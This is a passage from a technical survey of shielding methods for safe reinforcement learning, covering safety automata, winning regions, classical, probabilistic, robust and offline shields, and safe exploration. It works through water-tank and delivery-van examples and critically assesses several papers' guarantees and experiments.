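Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, whether the valve is open or closed. The learner tries to reduce the energy used for heating, which depends on the water level in an unknown way. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

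Linear temporal logic expresses such rules with operators for time. $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step, and $X\varphi$ means that it holds at the next one. The limits on the water are $G(\text{level}>0)$ and $G(\text{level}<100)$, and the rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A similar formula covers opening.

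These are all safety specifications, which means any violation shows up after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it. "The tank is eventually refilled" is not a safety specification, because a tank that has been low for an hour may still be refilled.

Standard algorithms turn such formulas into a safety automaton $(Q,q_0,\Sigma,\delta,F)$, a machine with a finite set of states $Q$ that starts in $q_0$. At each step it reads a symbol from $\Sigma$, here a pair of an observation and an action, and the function $\delta$ gives its next state. The system meets the specification as long as the automaton stays in the set $F$ of safe states. To check the valve rule, for example, the automaton only has to track the current setting and how recently it changed.

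The model of the environment, called the abstraction, is a second automaton that describes which observations can follow which actions, but not how likely they are. It can be much simpler than the real environment, and finite even if the environment has infinitely many states, but it must include everything the environment can do.

### Computing a winning region by hand

The next step combines the two automata into a game. A state of the game is a pair, with one state from each automaton. One player chooses the actions, and the other, the environment, chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. The winning region $W$ contains the states from which the first player can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that are safe now and repeatedly computes

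$$W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i:\text{ some action leads only to states in }W_i\}$$

until no more states drop out. This is the same backward reasoning that finds Xiong and colleagues' potentially unsafe states, but without a final step.

In a much smaller tank, the level is measured in whole litres and must stay between 1 and 5. With the valve open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres per step. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 or 1. A new setting must last two steps, so a valve that has just changed stays locked for one more step. The valve can be open or closed, and locked or free, so with five levels there are 20 states to check.

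The first round removes three states. If the valve has just closed at level 1, it must stay closed, and the last litre may flow out. If it has just opened at level 4 or 5, another 2 litres may flow in. In all three states the water is still within its limits and may stay there, but no action can guarantee that it will.

The second round removes nothing, because each of the remaining 17 states has an action that avoids these three. Those 17 states form the winning region, and the shield allows the following actions.

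| Valve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to change | Open | Stay closed | Stay closed | Stay closed | Stay closed |
| Open, free to change | Stay open | Stay open | Either | Close | Close |
| Just closed | Lost | Stay closed | Stay closed | Stay closed | Stay closed |
| Just opened | Stay open | Stay open | Stay open | Lost | Lost |

When the level is 2 and the valve is closed, the shield blocks opening it, two steps before the tank could overflow. The level could reach at most 4 at the next step, which is still safe, but the valve would then be locked open and the level could reach 6 one step later. In a tank this small, the learner has more than one safe action in only one state.

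If the tank held one litre less, no shield would exist. The first round removes the states where the valve has just closed at level 1 or just opened at level 3 or 4. The second removes the state at level 1 where the valve is closed but free to open, because keeping it closed may empty the tank and opening it may lead to level 3 with the valve locked open. The next round removes level 2 with a closed valve, since the level may fall to 1. After five rounds, no states are left.

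The game for the 100-litre tank has 602 states. The shield lets the valve close only at level 4 or above, and open only at level 93 or below. In three seconds at 2 litres per second, the level rises from 93 to 99, but from 94 it reaches 100.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each decision. In state $g$ with observation $l$, the list contains every action $a$ for which the next state $\delta(g,l,a)$ is in the winning region $W$. A post-posed shield enforces the same region after the learner chooses, by passing on safe actions unchanged and replacing an unsafe one with a safe one.

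A post-posed shield also works with an already trained policy, and the learner needs no information about the shield. The learner can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. When none of the proposed actions is safe, choosing the best replacement is still an open problem, according to *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025). Their method picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, which need not be the best in the long run.

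When the shield replaces an action, the learner can assign the action it proposed either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. If it assigns the replacement's reward, training does not discourage unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Even with a penalty, the final policy may include some unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training in both cases.

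### The guarantee and its premises

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, with the shield in place, every sequence of observations and actions satisfies the specification, during training and afterwards, whatever the learner does. The shield also never blocks all actions at once. Unlike the theorems about unknown CMDPs, this one has no failure probability $\delta$. It requires that:

- the abstraction covers everything the environment can do;
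- the shield observes correctly whatever the specification and the abstraction depend on;
- the system starts in the winning region.

The guarantee no longer holds if the abstraction omits even one possible transition. Suppose the small tank has a leak that occasionally raises the outflow to 2 litres, which the abstraction does not allow. At level 2 with a closed valve, the shield requires the valve to stay closed, and the leak empties the tank in one step. Opening the valve would have let in at least 1 litre and kept the tank from running dry, so in this case the shield forces the violation.

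If the leak first appears at level 4, the tank survives with 2 litres left, but the shield has observed something that its model rules out. The first player in the game then wins automatically, because the designers required safety only in environments that match the abstraction. The shield therefore allows every action from then on. Shutting the system down after such a mismatch would be much safer, if the system has a safe way to stop.

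Adding the leak to the abstraction does not solve the problem either. With an outflow of up to 2 litres and a guaranteed inflow of only 1, the environment can drain a tank of any size even while the valve is open, so the winning region is empty. A more cautious abstraction covers more real behaviour, but it can leave no actions for the shield to allow.

A faulty sensor has similar effects. Suppose the valve is open and the level is 2, but the sensor reads 3. The shield allows the valve to close, and two steps later the tank may be dry. If the designers know how the observations relate to the true state, the shield can keep track of every state the system might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines winning regions over these sets of possible states, called beliefs, and allows an action only if all possible next states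 remain inside. This requires a model that can be exponentially large.

### How little a shield can block

A shield that blocked every change of the valve might also be safe for a while, but it would be useless for learning. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which taking that action would risk a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls the strategy behind such a shield maximally permissive, meaning that it disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

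The shield can still block actions that are safe in the real environment, because it relies on the abstraction. It also blocks actions that are unlikely to cause harm. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) models the tank with an inflow of 1 or 2 litres and an outflow of 0 or 1, all equally likely. If the valve opens at level 94, the tank overflows within three seconds only if the level rises by 2 every time, which has a probability of 1 in 64, but the shield still blocks opening the valve. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows an advantage of tolerating no risk: such a shield can allow every safe policy, which is not always possible with a risk threshold above zero.

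### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task.

| Task | What the shield enforces | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Simulated car | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
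| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any divers on board | Not reported |
| Water tank | Limits on the level and on valve changes | Under 1 second |

On the grids, only the unshielded robots received penalties for violations. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. For the tank, the shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took much less time.

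The car example shows that an abstraction can be simple. The learner used a neural network and controlled the heading in a 480×480-pixel world, but the shield only needed data on which side a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by 7.5 degrees, so a car heading straight for a wall needs about 23 pixels to turn parallel to it, and the 60-pixel threshold leaves enough room for that turn.

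The shield's design affected which path the robot learned. On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it proposed three ranked actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. When it proposed only one action or was penalized for rejected ones, it settled on a worse path.

These are small problems with good models. The abstraction was exact on both grids, so those experiments could not test what happens when it is wrong. A shield is also limited by its specification. In Seaquest, the shield enforced both rules about surfacing without changing the score, but neither rule covers enemies, so a submarine that follows both can still be destroyed.

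### What a shield costs in performance

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield does not prevent convergence, even though it restricts exploration and overrides the learner. The shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges on this one. The learner must be able to observe the shield's state, though. In the small tank at level 3, the learner can close an open valve if the valve is free to change, but not if it has just opened. A learner that sees only the level and the valve's setting cannot tell these cases apart. When the shield replaces an action, it must also choose the replacement by a rule that does not change over time.

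*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026) goes further, proving that the learner can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. It studies safety filters, which do the same job as post-posed shields but work directly on the original states, including continuous ones, instead of a finite abstraction.

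They require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safely forever, which corresponds to the winning region, and let $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are sure to keep it there. A perfect filter $\phi$ leaves these actions unchanged and replaces every other action with one of them. For any estimate $V$ of future rewards,

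$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)]\big\}=\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]\big\}.$$

The left side is the learner's problem with the filter in place, and the right side is the problem of finding the best safe policy. The two are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward under the filter is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward, as long as the filter stays on after training.

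The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The learning algorithm must also converge under its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, and those conditions must still hold with the filter in place. The theorem guarantees convergence only in the long run, with no bound on how quickly it happens.

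Oh and colleagues claim to have resolved the misconception that enforcing safety limits performance. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because it compares the learner only with policies that never risk a failure. A perfect filter would keep the delivery van on the slow road, where it would earn 0.6 per trip instead of the 0.8 possible with a limit of one crash per 100 trips. The safety requirement can greatly reduce reward, but the filter doesn't reduce it further.

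In the experiments, a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark either drove to a goal among pillars or followed a circle as fast as possible inside a walled square. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether each proposed action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a near stop without a collision. The experiments compared both filters with an unfiltered soft actor-critic learner and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), using five training runs each.

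The simulation-based filter had no violations in either task. The neural filter had some, but fewer than the two unfiltered methods. On the goal task, the learners with filters earned about as much reward as the unfiltered one, and CPO reached the same level only after much longer training. On the circle task, the learner with the simulation-based filter earned clearly more reward than all the others and learned faster. Oh and colleagues think this is because the reward for speed drives an unfiltered car into the walls, so blocking those attempts leaves the learner with more useful data.

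Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The neural one makes mistakes, and the simulation-based one blocks any action after which its fallback cannot stop the car in time, even if some other policy could. The results therefore suggest that a fairly permissive filter is good enough on these tasks. Exact computation is impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations have 40 or 72.

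The filters also required a lot of training. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that the safety policy behind them took two million training steps, while the methods were compared over only 100,000 or 150,000. The reported violations include only those from training the task policy. Leaving out the filter's training hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real car the collisions needed to train it would count too.

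### Shields that adapt to new requirements

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety specification keeps changing. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step is slow, and preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, since even a 20×20 grid in which each cell is either blocked or free has $2^{400}$ arrangements.

Corsi and colleagues instead compute in advance, for each cell, a shield that keeps the robot out of that cell. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, the program combines their shields and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. However, shields that work separately can conflict. In the tank that was one litre too small, always keeping the valve closed prevents an overflow and always keeping it open prevents the tank from running dry, but no strategy can guarantee both. The program therefore also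 removes states where no action is allowed by all the shields, then actions that could lead to those states, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The result is the most permissive shield for the combined specification, relative to the grid model.

The robot must also be safe from obstacles it can't see yet. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the robot's field of view as blocked. If the robot moves and its state is outside the new shield's domain, it keeps using the old shield until its state is in the domain of a newer one. They prove that the robot always has a safe action, provided it had one at the start and no obstacle moves.

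In simulation, the preparation took about 3 minutes for a coarse grid and 19 minutes for a fine one, which blocks fewer actions needlessly. Each grid was tested on 70 random navigation problems. Adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new one. But the robot in the model acts every 0.1 seconds, so a real one would often have to wait for its shield. The robot never collided with anything, but it sometimes got stuck, because standing still forever satisfies the specification. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles specifications that also require progress (liveness), and adapts by repairing the specification itself.

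The limits of the machine can be uncertain too. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, consider a train that has to stop before a point $e$ on the track. At position $x$ and speed $v$, it may accelerate at rate $A$ for the next $T$ seconds only if

$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b}\le e,$$

where $b$ is the braking rate it can rely on. At 20 metres per second, with $A=1$ and $T=1$, the train needs about 462 metres of free track if the shield can only count on $b=0.5$. If measurements on the way show that $b$ is at least 0.9, 266 metres are enough. An expert proves in advance that the rule is safe for every valid bound, so the train only has to update the number. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee then holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

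## Shields for probabilistic safety and learned models

Unlike the water tank, many random environments have no known worst case that an absolute shield could plan for. If a gust can push a drone into a wall from anywhere in a room, even with a probability of one in a million, such a shield has nothing to allow. Designers can then only require that the probability of ever reaching a bad state be at most some limit $\lambda$. (In this section $\lambda$ is a probability, not a Lagrange multiplier.)

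### A local rule and what it adds up to

Suppose the designers know the MDP. Let $p(s)$ be the highest probability of staying safe that any policy achieves from state $s$, and $p(s,a)$ the probability if the agent first takes action $a$ and then behaves as safely as possible. A δ-shield allows the action if

$$p(s,a)\;\ge\;\delta\,p(s).$$

Here $\delta$ is the shield's tolerance, not a theorem's failure probability. The rule adapts to situations where some risk is unavoidable. If the safest action has a 90% chance of staying safe, a shield with $\delta=0.99$ allows any action with at least an 89.1% chance of staying safe.

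Risk can accumulate under this shield because $p(s,a)$ is calculated assuming the safest possible behaviour after $a$, which the shield does not enforce. Suppose each of 50 steps offers a safe action and a faster one that causes a crash 1% of the time. With $\delta=0.99$, the faster action passes the test at every step. An agent that always takes it survives all 50 steps with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

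A stricter $\delta$ can solve the problem, but it makes the shield too restrictive. To keep the survival probability at 95% even if the agent uses the full tolerance at all 50 steps, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.999. The shield would then block even a single use of the faster action, although the agent could take it five times and still survive with 95% probability.

The rule in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* compares risks instead of chances of survival. It allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is at most the lowest risk available. If a safe action exists, the lowest risk is zero, so the rule blocks every action with any risk. When some risk is unavoidable, the rule can be far too lenient. In the paper's example, the agent faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end and can also take an optional 10% risk at each of two earlier steps. With $\delta=0.5$, the shield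 allows both optional risks, and the total risk rises from 10% to 27.1%. Another variant allows a fixed amount of risk above the minimum. If that amount is 0.01, the agent in the 50-step example again survives only 61% of the time.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, make such shields practical for large environments without analysing every state in advance. A robot crossing a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield uses that time to compute the risks of its next options over a limited horizon. The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake. The rule only limits how much riskier each decision can be than the safest one, so these extra risks can still add up over a game, although the researchers say that the shields guarantee safety.

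### Why past risks count

Suppose the limit in the example with two optional risks is 20%. Taking one of them brings the total to 19% and taking both brings it to 27.1%, so the shield may allow the second only if the agent declined the first. The limit applies to the probability at the start, so the first risk counts even if the agent survived it and now faces the same future as an agent that declined it.

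*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* defines a shield as a function of the history and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a probability distribution over actions. The shield returns either this distribution or a safer one. The history includes the distributions the agent used earlier as well as the actions it took, because taking a dangerous action with probability 0.01 uses far less of the allowed risk than taking it with certainty.

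The paper then states two desirable properties of a shield. Strong safety means that, whatever policy the agent proposes, the shielded policy reaches a bad state with probability at most $\lambda$. Strong permissiveness means that the shield leaves unchanged every policy that already meets this limit. For $\lambda=0$, the classical shield has both properties.

### Why no shield can have both properties

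The paper proves that, for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield has both. To illustrate the proof with the delivery van, suppose a dispatcher sends it north or south with equal probability. In each direction, the van can take a fast road, where 2% of trips end in a crash, or a slow road, where none do. The limit $\lambda$ is 0.01.

1. The shield's only inputs are the history and the proposed choice. When the van is in the north, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the south.
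2. A van that takes the fast road in the north and the slow road in the south crashes with probability $0.5\times0.02=0.01$. This policy meets the limit, so a strongly permissive shield must allow the fast road in the north.
3. By the same argument, with the directions exchanged, the shield must allow the fast road in the south.
4. Now take a van that uses the fast road in both directions. In the north, its history and choice are identical to those in step 2, and in the south to those in step 3. The shield must therefore allow its choice in both cases.
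5. This van crashes with probability 0.02, which is twice the limit, so the shield does not have strong safety.

The original proof has the same structure but uses a limit of 0.5 and risky actions that always lead to the bad state. With a limit of zero, there is no conflict because the policies in steps 2 and 3 are unsafe.

More computing power or a better model would not help, because the shield in the proof already has a perfect model. Designers can change only the first premise, by requiring the van to submit its whole policy before the dispatcher chooses a direction. The shield could then distinguish the three policies.

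### Shields that keep one property

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation it did not happen to reach. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and allows a choice if the sum stays at or below $\lambda$ minus the unavoidable risk. The shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it is not strongly safe. In the example, each fast road adds 0.01, so the van may use both. With ten equally likely directions and a 10% crash rate on every fast road, the shield would allow all ten fast roads, and the total risk would be ten times the limit.

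A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere, and allows a risk only after the agent has declined enough other risks. It is strongly safe, but it blocks both of the van's fast roads. In the paper's experiments, it allowed the same actions as a classical shield.

Saturated shields lie between these two. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. One such shield allows the fast road only in the north. Another lets the van take it with a probability of up to 0.3 in the north and up to 0.7 in the south. The paper proves that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and some may block the most rewarding policies.

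To build a shield of this kind, the program first allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of choices the agent proposed, adding each one if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters, because a useless choice early in the log can use up allowed risk that a valuable later one would have needed.

The program can also start without a log and learn from the agent's proposals, but it must wait until an episode ends before allowing a new choice. If it updated the shield immediately, it would allow the fast road in the north whenever the van went north and the fast road in the south whenever the van went south. The crash probability would again be 0.02.

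The experiments compared these shields on small grid worlds and a battery management task. The table shows the results for an agent that maximised reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | Limit | Classical shield | δ-shield with a fixed extra risk | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
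| Battery management | 0.01 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.2 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

On the battery task, the δ-shield blocked nothing and the risk was almost 48 times the limit. On the large drone task, it met the limit and was more permissive than the online shield. A δ-shield may therefore work well on a particular problem, but someone has to check the total risk separately. In most cases, shields built from logs took about 40,000 construction steps to approach their final permissiveness. All these results assume that the designers know the exact transition probabilities.

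### Robust shields built from samples

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. They sample each action in each state many times and compute a confidence interval for every transition probability. These intervals define a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities for each action. The shield guards against the worst of them, as if an adversary chose the probabilities after seeing the agent's action.

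Their shield keeps track of a risk budget $y$, which starts at $\lambda$. At each step, the agent proposes an action and a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. If $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of plausible transition probabilities, the shield accepts the proposal when

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\;\le\; y .$$

Each $v(s')$ must be at least the worst-case risk that the agent cannot avoid from $s'$, which is 1 for a bad state. When the agent randomises, the condition applies to the average over its proposals. The expected budget never rises, and entering a bad state requires a budget of 1, so the probability of ever entering one is at most $\lambda$. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov function limits expected cost in a similar way.

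According to the abstract, every policy this shield admits is safe and every safe policy is admissible. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, despite the apparent conflict, because the two results use different definitions.

The main difference is that the agent, here the van, must reveal how it divides its budget of 0.01 between north and south before the dispatcher chooses a direction. It can assign 0.02 to the north and nothing to the south, or assign 0.01 to each and toss a coin to choose the road. To use both fast roads, it would need 0.02 in each direction, which the shield rejects. Step 1 of the impossibility proof therefore no longer applies.

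"Optimal" is also weaker than strong permissiveness. The formal definition requires only that, for every safe policy, the shield allow some policy with nearly the same reward. A policy counts as safe only if it meets the limit under all plausible transition probabilities. With few samples, this excludes many policies that would be safe in the real environment.

These guarantees require the agent to learn how to divide its risk as well as how to act. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to help it divide the risk.

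### How much data a robust shield needs

Showing a crash rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 crash-free trips, or 368 with the two-sided intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use. If the model has 1,000 transitions and all the intervals must hold at once, it takes 1,055. Showing the same 1% bound for a run of 50 such steps, each in a different state, takes about 53,000 samples of each step, because the adversary can choose the worst probability every time.

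The designers can avoid collecting many of these samples if they know which transitions are impossible. Otherwise, they must assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists, since no number of samples can show that an event never happens.

A simpler method is to treat the observed frequencies as exact, but this can be dangerous. If the van makes ten test trips on the fast road, there is an 82% chance that none ends in a crash. If none does, the estimated crash rate is zero, and the shield lets the van use the fast road every time.

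The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields that used the observed frequencies often broke the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it throughout, and their reward approached that of a shield with exact knowledge as the number of samples increased. In some tasks, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed.

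These measurements are weak evidence of safety on their own, because the researchers checked each policy on only 15 episodes. A policy that violates the requirement in 10% of episodes has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. The main evidence for the robust shields is therefore the theorem, which holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities.

### Shields built from old records

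In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's past records, and cannot experiment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from such a dataset. It assumes that the designers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is.

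Their method also computes intervals and worst-case risks, and blocks any action whose risk is at least a threshold $\theta$. They combine this shield with a technique that keeps the old policy wherever the data are too sparse to justify a change. The shield also applies to the old policy, so neither the old policy nor the new one can take a blocked action.

To stay tractable, the shield ignores past risk. With high probability, the agent can follow every allowed action with behaviour that keeps the risk within $\theta$. But as with the δ-shield, risk can still accumulate over many steps. With $\theta=0.2$, the shield allows an action with a 19% risk whenever safe behaviour is possible afterwards. If such an action is available at ten steps in a row, an agent that takes it each time has a 12% chance of survival.

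The experiments also sometimes provided less data than the intervals need. On an 8×8 grid with four actions and three possible outcomes each, an action needs about 480 observations before its estimated probabilities are accurate to within 0.1. When no action in a state meets the threshold, the program allows the action closest to it and any others with nearly the same risk, but the guarantee does not cover this fallback.

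Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shield improved results most when the dataset was small, probably also when the program had to use the fallback most often. On Pacman, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the size of the dataset. They judged safety from the reward, which is negative only in unsafe states, so a negative result indicates a risk, but a positive one does not show that the policy is safe.

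### ProSh and the accuracy of its critic

A robot with continuous movements has too many states for a table of intervals. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) instead train a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. Their algorithm, ProSh, gives the agent a budget for expected cost. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed this budget, the shield mixes in the safest action, according to the critic's estimates, until the estimated total cost is within the budget.

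The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error $\Delta$ over all states and actions. If the starting budget $x_0$ is large enough to cover the estimated unavoidable cost, and later costs have a discount factor of $\gamma$, the expected cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.05 in a single state adds 10 to the bound. Four of the six test tasks had a threshold of 10, so for those tasks the theorem would guarantee only that the cost is at most twice the threshold. Nobody can measure $\Delta$ directly, because that would require knowing the true costs in states the robot has never visited.

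ProSh is provably near-optimal only in deterministic environments. In a random one, a fixed formula divides the budget among the next states, so the agent cannot choose how to divide it. In the dispatcher example, the van would get a budget of 0.01 in both directions. It could choose randomly between the roads in each direction, but it could not take all its risk in the north, even if the fast road there were far more rewarding.

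ProSh kept the average cost below the threshold throughout training on two simulated running tasks, and after a few steps on two circular driving tasks. On two tasks with a goal and hazards, the average was mostly below the threshold, but some runs exceeded it. One competing algorithm was safer there but earned almost no reward. These results, each from three training runs, suggest that the critic was accurate enough on these tasks, but neither the theorem nor the experiments support the claim of "strict safety during training" in the paper's conclusion.

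### Option shielding

Probabilistic logic shields use explicit rules instead of a model of the environment. The designers write a small logic program, for instance that moving into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe, and the program computes the probability that each action is safe given uncertain sensor readings. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the shielded policy is

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)} .$$

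This makes unsafe actions less likely, but it blocks an action only if its probability of being safe is zero. If the van would take the fast road on 99% of trips, and that road is 98% safe, the shielded van still takes it on about 98.98% of trips.

Such a shield usually evaluates only the next step. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply the same formula to options, which are sequences of actions such as driving to the next intersection. An option's safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, and a critic learns to estimate this value from experience. They prove that the calculation behind the critic has a unique solution but do not bound the number of violations.

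Tests of the method used simulated city maps with correct rules and noise-free sensors. On one map, the car repeated its previous move 30% of the time, whatever it chose to do, so a one-step shield could react too late to avoid pedestrians. Compared with that shield, option shielding reduced violations by 98% when the critic was trained beforehand and by 75% when the critic learned along with the policy.

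### Who bears the risk while the samples are collected

The robust shield gives no guarantee until it is built, and building it requires sampling every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. If the van needs 1,055 trips on the fast road, it will crash about 21 times before it has any protection. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoided real crashes by sampling from a simulator, but the resulting intervals describe the simulator rather than the real roads. If the simulated roads have more grip than the real ones, more samples will make the designers more confident in a crash rate that is too low.

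The people in old records have already borne the risk. Galesloot and colleagues generated their experimental data with policies that chose actions at random half the time on three benchmarks and 95% of the time on the fourth. A hospital could not treat patients that way, so its records would contain few examples of unusual treatments, and the shield would have little basis for allowing them.

When the critic learns during training, its estimates are worst in the early episodes, so the risk falls on whoever is nearby then. ProSh can allow for this by starting with a budget below the limit, but the designers have to guess how large the critic's errors will be. Pretraining, as in option shielding, moves the problem to an earlier phase, where the agent may still try unsafe options to gather data.

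A robust shield could in principle collect its own data safely by mixing a few trials into a known safe policy, as S-OPS does. The van would start by taking the fast road on one trip in 100. At that rate, its first ten trials on the fast road would take about 1,000 trips. As the interval narrows, a new shield could allow the fast road more often, provided the designers divide the allowed failure probability among all the shields they build.

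## Learning where mistakes cannot be undone

A robust shield requires samples of every action. If one of the actions leads into a trap, an agent that cannot be reset cannot collect these samples, because trying that action once would end its sampling. Such an agent must either avoid states it may be unable to leave or learn about them from someone who already knows them.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to go home. They compare it to a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land at any moment, and to skiers who avoid a valley that has no lift. The agent starts in a home state $s_0$ and has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the transition probabilities $P$ that it considers possible. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is δ-safe if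 some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\;\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}(\text{the agent reaches } s_0)\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the required chance of getting home, so a larger $\delta$ is safer. The same return policy has to work across the whole belief. Otherwise the definition would allow a robot to enter a place where it knows that one of two exits leads home but not which one. A list of safe states and actions would not be enough, because an action with a small chance of breaking the robot may be acceptable once but not a thousand times.

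Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower limit on the chance of return. They replace the belief with the average transition probabilities $p$ and subtract a penalty whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\max\{0,\;p(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\}\big].$$

The program first finds the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the most informative exploration policy whose penalised chance of getting home is at least $\delta$.

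One of their grid worlds shows why the penalty is needed. The robot can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. After a move east, its way back leads over a square it has not seen, and one of the five possible heights of that square would block it, so the true chance of return is 0.8. Under the average probabilities, each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that kept trying would be certain to get home. In reality, a wall that stops the robot once will stop it every time. The penalty is 0.32 per attempt and the average number of attempts is 1.25, which brings the estimated chance of return down to $1-0.4=0.6$. This estimate is safe, but it puts the chance of failure at twice its true value, and the robot will not make the move if $\delta$ is above 0.6.

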